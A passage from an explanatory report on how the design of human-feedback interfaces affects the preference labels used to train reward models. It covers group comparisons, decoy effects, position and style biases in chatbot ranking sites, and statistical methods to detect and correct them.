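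In 40 of the 71 attempts, participants considered what could go wrong with the task's requirements. Even when they had evidence that revealed the fault, they did not always end up with a correct program. Success depends on completing several steps, so people who complete each of three steps 80% of the time will succeed only 51% of the time.

*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Their most common worry, which 13 of them shared, was that a subtle bug would pass review.

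### What this costs a team that wants comparisons

In all these experiments, people judged one run at a time, but we can roughly estimate how well they would compare two, one right and one wrong. If raters catch the wrong result 54% of the time, as in the checklist experiment, and otherwise pick a run at random, they will choose the right one 77% of the time. At nearly four minutes per run, they can compare seven or eight pairs an hour. By the formula used earlier for clips, that hour yields less than two bits of information, compared with about 159 bits in the example with 5-second clips.

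Dividing a run at natural milestones might improve on this. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 programmers preferred to check an agent's work at key milestones rather than constantly. A rater could judge whether the agent understood the request, then whether its plan was safe, then whether the finished work met the requirements. Each judgment would involve less material and, as with short video segments, would give the reward model information about which part went wrong. The rater would still need to see the original request and earlier decisions at every stage.

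## Do larger groups and visual aids improve the feedback?

Raters can make only so many comparisons in an hour, so researchers have tried to get more out of each one. Some show whole groups of clips, some point out details that raters tend to miss, and some teach raters what to base their choices on. Any of these might improve accuracy, so that raters pick the better behavior more often. They might instead improve agreement, either between raters or between a rater's first and second answers to the same question, or only save time.

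### Turning one choice into many pairs

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people judge groups of robot clips instead of single ones. Their software first measures how similar the recorded behaviors are, allowing for differences in timing, so that a slow jump can match a fast one. It then merges the most similar behaviors into small groups, and the small groups into larger ones.

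The rater sees the result as a circular chart. Segments on the inner ring stand for single behaviors, and segments farther out stand for groups. Gray lines mark suggested comparisons, on which the reward models disagree, and colored lines show comparisons the rater has already made. The chart leaves out the reward models' predicted scores, which could anchor the rater's judgments.

Clicking on a segment opens its videos. The rater selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong or moves them to the other group, and chooses the group that comes closer to the desired behavior. If the groups contain $m$ and $n$ clips, the software turns this choice into $\max(m,n)$ pairs, with every clip in at least one pair. A choice between a group of five and a group of three produces five pairs. Pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other would produce 15, but when Kompatscher and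 colleagues tried that, the agents often stopped improving while their behavior was still mediocre.

Even when a person picks the better group, some of the resulting pairs of clips can be ranked wrongly. Suppose the clips in one group are worth 8, 7 and 3 points, and those in the other are worth 5, 4 and 2. The first group is better on average, but if the software pairs its worst clip with the other group's best, the reward model will be trained to prefer a 3-point clip to a 5-point one. The method therefore works best when the clips in each group are nearly equal in quality.

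### A 69% gain with simulated raters

Agents trained with this interface earned 69% more reward than agents trained on ordinary pairs. The raters in this test were programs that knew the true reward and made random errors. They gave feedback on six simulated tasks, and each method had five training runs per task.

One program judged single pairs and another judged groups, and an algorithm chose the pairs and groups. A third program simulated a person using the chart. It picked groups by their true average reward so that its comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good behavior. A real rater would have to find such groups by watching clips, so this program had an advantage.

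The 69% also seems to be a gap on a rescaled axis rather than an ordinary percentage. To combine the six tasks, the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. They report that the interactive version beat single pairs by 69.34%, that groups chosen by the algorithm beat single pairs by 41.3%, and that the interactive version beat the algorithm's groups by 28.04%. The 28.04% is exactly the difference between the other two figures, as it would be if all three were gaps on the rescaled axis. With ordinary percentages, the interactive version's lead over the algorithm's groups would be about 20%.

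Groups also gave the reward model more data, so the researchers ran a control in which every method supplied the same number of pairs.

| Method | Average number of pairs in the main test | Average rescaled reward with equal numbers of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairs chosen by the algorithm | 400 | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by the algorithm | 1,209 | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen interactively | 690 | 0.92 |

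In the control, the algorithm's groups did significantly worse than single pairs. The interactive version did best, but its lead over single pairs was not statistically significant.

A likely reason for the poor result is that pairs from one group choice all depend on a single judgment and show similar behaviors. The reward model therefore learns less from five such pairs than from five separate judgments. However, the control puts groups at a disadvantage, because they need fewer judgments to reach the same number of pairs. Giving each method the same amount of rater time is a fairer test.

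### What ten experts achieved

Kompatscher and colleagues asked ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning to train the one-legged robot Hopper with both interfaces. Each expert gave feedback for 21 minutes per interface, and the researchers varied which interface came first.

| | Single pairs | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs produced, relative to single pairs | 100% | 186.7% |
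| Pairs that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The interactive interface thus produced 86.7% more pairs in the same time. Because one group choice can produce several pairs, the experts may have made fewer decisions. If the average group choice produced four pairs, they made fewer than half as many decisions as they did with single pairs.

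The error rate fell by only two percentage points, and the researchers report no significance test for the drop. Seeing several similar clips may help a rater, because misjudgments of individual clips can cancel out. But the experts found about a third of their group comparisons themselves and may have chosen easy ones. A group also doesn't protect against a content-linked effect, because a camera angle that flatters one clip will flatter all the similar clips in its group.

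Seven of the ten experts trained a better robot with groups, but a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in six if the interfaces were equally good. The difference in average reward was not significant either. The clearest benefit of groups was therefore more data per minute, and the evidence for better accuracy was weaker.

The experts found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and the one who trained the best robot called it "more cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviors per round and using well-trained raters who can concentrate.

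### How a third option changes a choice between two

A team could also show three or more separate behaviors and ask for the best one. But an extra option can change people's preference between the first two. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, give the example of a shopper who can't decide between a 500 ml bottle of water for $1.19 and a bottle of cola for $1.99. Then the shopper notices a 250 ml bottle of water for $1.09. The larger bottle of water now looks like a bargain, because it costs only 10 cents more for twice as much, and the shopper may choose it over the cola.

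This is the decoy effect. The decoy is clearly worse than one option, called the target, but not clearly worse than the other. In the standard test, some people choose between two items and others choose from the same two plus a decoy. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) traces this test to a 1982 study by Huber and colleagues.

The same thing could happen with robots. Suppose robot A clears a table in 40 seconds but spills some water, while robot B takes 60 seconds and spills nothing. Raters are evenly split between them. The team then adds robot C, which takes 80 seconds and also spills nothing, so it is worse than B but not clearly worse than A. If 38% of raters now choose A, 57% choose B and 5% choose C, B gets three votes for every two that A gets. Although neither A nor B has changed, a reward model would now score B 0.4 points higher than A.

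The model makes this mistake because of how it handles longer lists. For a set of options with scores $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The ratio of A's votes to B's then depends only on their two scores, whatever else is on the screen. This assumption is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A third option can also do the opposite and take votes from the option it resembles. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a program that guesses people's favorite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the votes. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" with 50% and split the rest between "cat" and "feline". The formula instead predicts a third of the votes for each, as if some people who prefer dogs would switch to cats because cats now had two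 names.

Xu and colleagues showed that the mix of answers compared together can reverse what a reward model learns. They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more detailed ones from GPT-4 to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 also acted as the raters and was instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When the raters compared one short answer with one detailed answer, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When they compared one short answer with three detailed ones, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the short answers higher.

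The three detailed answers split 70% of the votes, so each gets about 23%, while the short answer gets 30%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each vote into several pairs might give more reliable results. But in this example, the short answer would still come out ahead if each vote counted as a win over the other three answers. Out of 100 raters, the 30 who chose the short answer would give it 90 wins over detailed ones, while the other 70 would give detailed answers only 70 wins over it, so the short answer would win 56% of these pairs. Asking for a full ranking, as PRISM-X did with its four chatbots, would solve the problem, because 70% of raters would place the short answer last.

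### Do decoys affect feedback on AI?

The closest evidence from human raters concerns search engines. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Eickhoff in which crowd workers judged how relevant documents were to a search. Workers tended to rate an irrelevant document as more relevant when they saw it next to an even worse one. This is a decoy effect in feedback on a related technology, since developers use such judgments to train and test search engines.

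Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in records of 2,685 searches. People were more likely to click on a document, and rated it as more useful, when a similar but much less relevant one appeared near it. Those who knew less about the topic gave such documents higher ratings. This fits Hsee's finding that people rely more on comparisons when they can't judge something on its own. But the researchers did not add the decoys themselves, so other differences between the documents may explain part of the result.

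AI models can also show the decoy effect when they do the choosing. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), models chose a job candidate more often after the researchers added a similar but weaker one. The paper also notes that in people, the effect can be negligible or reversed, depending on how the decoy compares with the other options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found no decoy effect in an AI model called Jev. Adding a similar option reduced support for the original, as in the example of cats and felines. On closely contested items, adding a near-duplicate changed Jev's top choice 31% of the time.

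None of these experiments had people compare AI behaviors with and without a decoy. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) warned that offering more than two options might change the results, but did not test this. Split votes are the more certain danger because they follow from the formula whenever a list contains several similar answers, while decoys require raters to change their minds about the original two.

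### Showing raters what they overlook

Raters who see only two clips can still miss important differences between them. In *FARPLS* (2024), Lyu, Das and colleagues first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table to a set of bins. One participant did not notice a can bumping the table. Another at first thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, then changed priorities after seeing the robot pick up a fallen one.

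The researchers then built an interface, also called FARPLS, to help with both problems. It shows two videos side by side, with buttons that replay key moments such as collisions or the can's highest point. A chart for each video shows that attempt's most unusual feature, such as the length of the arm's path, and how it compares with the other attempts. Early pairs cover varied behavior so that raters can see what is normal before they settle on their criteria. The software occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then shows praise to raters who give the same answer and a suggestion to take a break to those who don't.

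In the main experiment, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 others used plain side-by-side videos. Each judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

| | Plain videos | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Average total time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Confidence out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.3 (not significantly different) |
| Mental effort out of 7 | 3.3 | 3.0 (not significantly different) |

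FARPLS made raters more consistent but 39% slower. A rough calculation suggests that these effects nearly cancel out. Suppose every rater has a fixed preference for each pair and sometimes picks the other clip by accident. Raters who give the same answer 79% of the time, as with plain videos, would be making this mistake in about 12% of their choices. At the 89% reached with FARPLS, they would be making it in about 6%. By the information formula used earlier for clip length, an hour of rating would then yield about 145 bits with plain videos and 150 with FARPLS. The advantage of FARPLS might grow with practice, because people using it sped up more during the session.

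These bits measure how faithfully the answers record a rater's own preference, not whether that preference is good. A rater who always chose the shorter path would be perfectly consistent even if path length didn't matter. Lyu and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with and did not train a reward model, so the experiment shows that raters were more consistent with FARPLS, but not that they were more accurate. It also can't show which part of the interface helped, because FARPLS changed the charts, replay buttons, order of the pairs and feedback messages at once.

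Some evidence suggests that raters took more into account with FARPLS. Of the 21 people who watched plain videos, 18 said they had not noticed how much power the robot used, 14 had not noticed the force of its contact with objects, and 8 had not noticed the can's orientation. People using FARPLS reported noticing all 11 features on the researchers' list. Power and force, like the torques in the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, are invisible in an ordinary video, so raters can't take them into account without such an aid.

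But somebody has to choose what to display. FARPLS highlights unusual features, which aren't always important. One participant turned to less important features, such as power use, when two attempts were too close to separate on the main criteria. That may be sensible, but it means the choice of chart can decide close comparisons.

### Teaching raters to follow a formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues influenced raters on purpose. Displaying points or regret worked in their delivery game, but outside a game the software usually can't calculate such numbers because it doesn't yet have a measure of what people want. So they also tested two methods that don't require these numbers.

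In the first method, the researchers taught people how to calculate a route's points or its regret, let them practice with feedback, and told them to choose on that basis. In a variation, people learned the calculation in the delivery game and then applied it in a game about a spaceship. The second method changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to count points, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to think about regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

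They also tried new wording in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Good decisions don't always lead to good outcomes in this version, so they designed one of the questions to capture a third measure, how much a route improved the vehicle's prospects.

| Method | People per group | Intended basis for choices | Did choices shift toward it? | Better agents than without steering? |
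|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | 10 | Points | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | 10 | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | 10 | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | 10 | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | 9 | Points | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | 9 | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | 10 | Improved prospects | Not significantly | Yes |
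| New question, random tunnels | 10 | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

In two rows, the choices that fit the formula better did not produce better agents. People who learned to count points did so, but the resulting agents were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that several scoring systems based on points can explain the same choices. For example, adding a point to every move doesn't change how two equally long routes rank, but an agent trained on the new scores might keep driving around instead of finishing the delivery. In the other row, people who learned about regret and then switched games did not follow it more closely than the control group, but their choices led to better agents.

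Each group had so few people that some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also judged the agents' results from graphs, without a significance test. They suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game tired people out. People in the control groups already tended to choose by regret, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In the game with tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about the vehicle's prospects, but the wording shifted choices significantly toward regret.

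The experiments mainly measured how well choices fit a formula, not how accurate the choices were or how much raters agreed. The agents' performance comes closer to testing accuracy, because the researchers had set the true scores.

### More usable labels or the designer's preferences?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that steering changes how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Training a reward model requires assuming some rule that connects what people want with what they choose. If raters follow a different rule, the model will learn the wrong goal even when every rater is careful. Steering is like a form that asks for income before tax, which makes the answers comparable without changing what anyone earns.

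They also point out that ordinary labels are an imperfect record of what people want. They cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from those answers, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. If every interface influences raters, it may be better to choose that influence deliberately.

The argument against steering raters is that it may remove the most useful part of their answers, their departures from the formula. In Knox and colleagues' example of a car speeding toward a wall, training people to count points would make their labels fit the formula better but remove their warning about the crash.

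The delivery game also avoids the hardest problem in most feedback on AI, which is finding out what people value. Everyone in the game learned what each event was worth, so the goal was settled and only the way of answering could vary. But if someone asks a chatbot about a lump on their neck, one answer might soothe them and another might urge them to see a doctor. Raters might prefer the first answer when asked about immediate outcomes and the second when asked about good decisions. Whoever writes the question therefore partly decides which kind of answer the chatbot learns to give.

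Steering is therefore easier to justify when a team already knows the goal and needs raters to recognize it, such as when a warehouse robot must avoid collisions. When the goal is in doubt, a better fit to the formula can't show that steering worked, because raters who ignored their own preferences and followed the formula would fit it perfectly. A better test would be to train one agent on steered labels and another on ordinary ones, then ask people who had not been steered which agent they prefer.

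Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a team could collect separate sets of labels, each based on a different rule, instead of choosing a single question. In a lottery, for example, labels based on points would show that winning is better than losing, and labels based on regret would show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A reward model could learn both if it were given the question each rater had answered.

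## How can a team detect and correct a format effect?

To measure a format effect, a team shows the same behavior in a different display and checks whether the votes change. Position effects are the easiest to test because swapping two clips needs no new footage. Adding one number to the Bradley–Terry formula can account for them.

### Adding position to the formula

As before, a position effect $b$ adds to the true gap $d$ when the better behavior is in the favored place and subtracts from it otherwise. The better behavior therefore wins with probability

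$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d \pm b)}}$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.5 and the position effect $b$ is 0.4. A position effect of this size would split the votes for two equal behaviors 60–40. The table compares it with a content-linked effect of the same size, such as a flattering camera angle on the better behavior.

| | Better behavior's wins in the favored place | Wins in the other place | Wins with random placement | Estimated gap |
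|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format effect | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| Position effect | 71.1% | 52.5% | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| Content-linked effect | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 0.90 |

Random placement almost eliminates the error from the position effect, but it doesn't correct for the camera angle, which nearly doubles the estimated gap. If the worse behavior had the flattering angle instead, people would choose the better behavior only 52.5% of the time, regardless of its position.

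Random placement works less well when the position effect is large, because the estimated gap can then be far smaller than the true one, as in the Copilot Arena example. Estimating $b$ along with the scores avoids this problem. In the table, a 71.1% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.9 and a 52.5% win rate to a gap of 0.1. The true gap is the midpoint, 0.5, and $b$ is half the difference, 0.4. This method works only if behaviors appear in both positions, because if A is always on the left, no amount of data can separate its quality from the effect of its position.

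Some public ranking sites already correct for format effects in their scoring formulas. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its chats with a single model into comparisons between two random models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula but did not publish their sizes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking with a similar constant term, plus another for the model the user was already talking to. Other sites rely on randomization alone. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two games built by AI agents in random order and vote for the better one, and the formula contains only the agents' scores.

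A single position term represents position bias as the same in every comparison, so it would miss order effects that cancel out, as in the earlier example of two robots clearing tables.

### Swapping pairs and repeating them

A swap test shows a rater the same pair of clips twice, with the sides reversed the second time. A rater who picks the left clip both times has chosen a different behavior each time. But raters also change their minds when the sides stay the same, so the team needs a baseline from other pairs that it repeats without swapping. In the FARPLS experiment, people watching plain videos changed their answers on 21% of repeated pairs. If another team found that answers changed on 21% of unswapped repeats and 35% of swapped ones, position would probably explain the extra 14 points.

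However, the number of changed verdicts is an insensitive measure of a position effect. Suppose a rater's two answers are independent and each follows the formula above, with a gap of 0.5 and a position effect of 0.4. The verdict would change on 45% of unswapped repeats and 49% of swaps, a difference that is easy to miss. The direction of the changes is more informative. The rater would choose the favored side both times in 34% of swapped pairs and the other side both times in 15%. Without a position effect, these shares would be equal.

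A team should look at both measures, because raters who favor opposite sides can cancel each other out in a direction count, but their verdicts would still change more often on swaps than on repeats. Showing plenty of other pairs between the two showings also helps, because a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

Neither test can detect a content-linked effect. To detect one, the team could record the same behavior from two angles and have raters compare each recording with the same rival.

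### Pairs with a known answer

Consistent raters may still be wrong, so teams also include pairs with a known answer. These are easy to make in simulations, where software can calculate the true reward, and in video-quality tests, where engineers add the damage themselves.

Many such pairs are too easy to reveal a format effect. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the chatbots' answers. Voters passed 100 of the 102 checks in which one answer was off topic. Yet in ordinary comparisons, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. The checks showed that people were reading, but not whether length had influenced them.

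The formula predicts that if an off-topic answer is 4 points worse, unbiased raters will reject it 98.2% of the time, and raters with a bias of 0.4 in its favor will still reject it 97.3% of the time. With a true gap of 0.5, the same bias lowers accuracy from 62.2% to 52.5%. The best test pairs are therefore close in quality, with the flattering format on the better behavior in half of them and on the worse behavior in the rest. Pairs of identical clips are also useful, because any preference between them must come from their positions or from chance.

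### Comparing two interfaces

To test a whole interface, a team can randomly assign raters to the old version or the new one and give both groups the same pairs. Letting raters choose their interface would spoil the test, because careful raters might prefer one version.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups in their experiments on steering raters. In their training experiment, they also replaced anyone who failed the checks on understanding and attention, and gave the replacement the same pairs to judge. Each group therefore judged the same set of pairs, so a difference between groups could not come from one group having easier pairs.

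If groups using different interfaces make different choices, at least one interface is affecting them, but the difference does not show which interface is better. The team can find out by giving both groups some close pairs with known answers. When no correct answer exists, as with two styles of poem, the team has to decide which interface better matches how people will use the system.

### How many comparisons are enough?

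Small format effects need surprisingly large tests. Suppose a team wants to know whether raters favor one side. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. If the true share for the favored side is $p$, the number of independent comparisons it needs is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

| True share for the favored side | Comparisons needed |
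|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 53% | 2,180 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Detecting a preference half as far from an even split takes roughly four times as many comparisons. Comparing two interfaces takes even more, because both results are uncertain. A team would need about 4,360 comparisons per interface, or about 8,700 in total, to tell a 53% share under one from a 50% share under the other.

These figures assume that every answer is independent, but one person's answers tend to lean the same way. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

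$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per rater and $\rho$ measures how alike one rater's answers are. If raters' individual preferences for the left side typically differ by about 11 percentage points from the average, $\rho$ is 0.05. With 50 answers each, the team then needs 3.45 times as many comparisons, so 2,180 becomes about 7,500, from 150 raters. With 10 answers each, it needs only about 3,200 comparisons, but from 316 raters. Recruiting more people is therefore usually more useful than asking the same people for more answers.

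Public sites have an advantage here because their votes can come mostly from people who each cast only a few. On Scale AI's site, users who had made fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the total. The French site compar:IA has collected enough votes to detect even a tiny preference for one position. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 of its votes and found that the model labeled A won 49.94% of them. If the votes were independent, the margin of error would be about a quarter of a percentage point. But the public data do not identify users, so nobody can check how alike each user's votes are. Zilinskas and colleagues note that the even split is consistent with the balanced way the dataset was built. If that process reassigned the labels A and B, the split would be weak evidence of how people responded to position.

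### Correcting for length and formatting

Ranking sites can't randomize everything. A model that tends to write long answers with bold type will do so on either side of the screen. Many sites therefore try to estimate how much style affects the votes and then subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced Arena's version in 2024, which adds a term for each feature of style:

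$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\cdots)}}$$

Here $z_1$ might be the difference in length and $z_2$ the difference in bold type, and each $\gamma$ is the weight that best fits the votes. Arena divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

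The corrected score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. Arena has shown corrected scores by default since May 2025, and compar:IA also corrects for style by default. Arena, then called LMArena, publicly released the software as Arena-Rank, a package that accepts extra terms.

The next table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning are when it is one standard deviation above its rival on a feature. For two equally good models, a 25% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

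| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round (October 2026) | Huang and colleagues, second round (October 2026) | Zilinskas and colleagues (July 2026 data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +18%* | +48% | +8% |
| Lists | +3% | +34% | +25% | +2%* |
| Headers | +2% | −1%* | +12%* | +7% |
| Bold type | +2% | +25% | −1%* | +11% |

An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. Arena's figures don't include margins of error. Zilinskas and colleagues measured differences differently from the others and also corrected for vocabulary and sentence structure, so their numbers can't be compared directly with the rest.

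Estimates of how much formatting affects votes are unstable. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds within about two weeks, using the same interface, and the weight for bold type went from substantial to nothing. They had only 795 usable votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, and the chatbots had changed in between. Zilinskas and colleagues had over a hundred times as many votes, but their figure for bold type still depended on what else they measured. It was 27% when they measured bold type alone, 19% when they included other formatting, and 11% when they added length and language. Long answers usually contain more bold type and lists, so the formula has to divide the credit among features that appear together.

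These choices can change which model ranks first. In Huang and colleagues' first round, a chatbot trained by NVIDIA led the best agent-trained one by 21 points, enough to win about 53% of votes when the two were compared. Correction cut the lead to one point. On compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, turning on the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

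### Is style a bias or part of the answer?

The main objection to style correction is that people may have good reasons to prefer a certain style. For example, raters might choose a medical answer for a necessary warning that also makes it longer. The formula may then attribute their choice to length and penalize other models whose answers are long for equally good reasons. Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024. They had studied existing votes, in which length and quality may rise together, and said they hoped to run randomized trials.

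Huang and colleagues' second round illustrates the difficulty. Before it, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it. The chatbot that improved most, trained by DeepSeek's model, narrowed its corrected gap to NVIDIA's chatbot from 207 points to 35, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens, only a few sentences, to 508. Since the correction should have removed the benefit of length, the longer answers may have been better.

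But the correction may also have removed too little. On compar:IA, being longer raised the odds of winning by 45% among short answers but only 6% among long ones. A single weight for length would correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether correction makes a ranking more accurate by comparing compar:IA's rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Correcting for formatting slightly reduced the match with all seven, though each difference was small enough to be chance. If style were mainly a bias, the match should have improved. On the broadest test, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70, and to 0.64 when they also corrected for length and language. That test did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large moves in the ranking were improvements. The researchers recommend publishing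 both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

Sites also have to decide which features count as style. In 2025, Arena tried adding emoji and emotional tone to the features it corrects for. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and correcting for tone moved cheerful models down the ranking and restrained ones up. Whether this correction is fair depends on whether users want cheerfulness. In August 2025, Arena also stopped correcting its search ranking for style by default, after noticing that style had different effects in search.

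Scale AI corrects for the time each answer takes to load. Its users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. This is the opposite of the bias that compar:IA's operators suspected. The random delays suggested earlier could settle which way the bias runs. A similar test for formatting would show the same text with and without bold type. Li and colleagues first proposed experiments of this kind, and Zilinskas and colleagues called for them two years later.

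### Does a different interface produce a different model?

A format effect might change individual votes without changing the model trained on them. *Annotation Sensitivity* tested this with labels instead of comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five screen designs for labeling the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One design put both questions on a single screen. The other four put them on separate screens, either tweet by tweet or in two long blocks, and varied which question came first.

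The share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% with the single screen to 33.5% when people answered the hate-speech question for all their tweets first. The researchers trained a separate language model on the labels from each design. On a combined test, accuracy at detecting offensive language ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. The model trained on single-screen labels did worst, even on test labels collected with the single screen. *Annotation Sensitivity* suggests that this design is probably the most common, since it takes the fewest clicks.

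The five models also made different predictions about the same tweets. Their agreement with one another on offensive language ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a different group of people used each design, so differences between the groups may explain part of the disagreement.

For reward models, the best evidence is about what raters know rather than screen layout. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had the same people compare chatbot answers under three conditions and measured how much each set of labels improved a reward model's average test score.

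| What raters had | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task, what a good answer needs, and guidelines | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines and AI models | 3.2 points |

The raters judged different answers in each condition, though the researchers matched the sets by task type and by how subjective and controversial they were. The raters with the most help may also have copied some of the AI's opinions, and a test score might not reveal this.

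Of the three studies, the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to agent training. Displaying a points total or regret beside each route changed people's choices and the agents trained on those choices. The three studies show that an interface can affect the trained model, but none isolated the effect of the position, length or camera angle of the behaviors being compared.

A team could run that test with the data from a comparison of two interfaces. It would train one reward model on each group's choices and count how often the two models disagree about new pairs. For a baseline, it could split the raters of one interface in half and train a model on each half's choices. If models from different interfaces disagree on 15% of new pairs, the display hardly matters when the baseline is 14% but matters a great deal when it is 5%.

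### Why agreement is not enough

Teams often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, but a biased display can also increase agreement. If the true gap between two behaviors is 0.5 and there is no format effect, two raters will choose the same behavior 53% of the time. If a flattering camera angle adds 0.4 to the better behavior, they will agree 59% of the time. If a much more flattering angle adds 2 to the worse behavior instead, they will agree 70% of the time, usually on the worse behavior.

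Position can also make raters agree when they have no real preference. If two programmers see the same two identical suggestions in the same order, and each has an 86% chance of choosing the top one, they will make the same choice 76% of the time. A team can prevent this by randomizing the positions separately for each rater. The programmers would then agree on a suggestion only half the time, as they should when the suggestions are identical. If the team instead randomizes each pair once and shows everyone the same arrangement, neither position gains an overall advantage, but agreement remains inflated.
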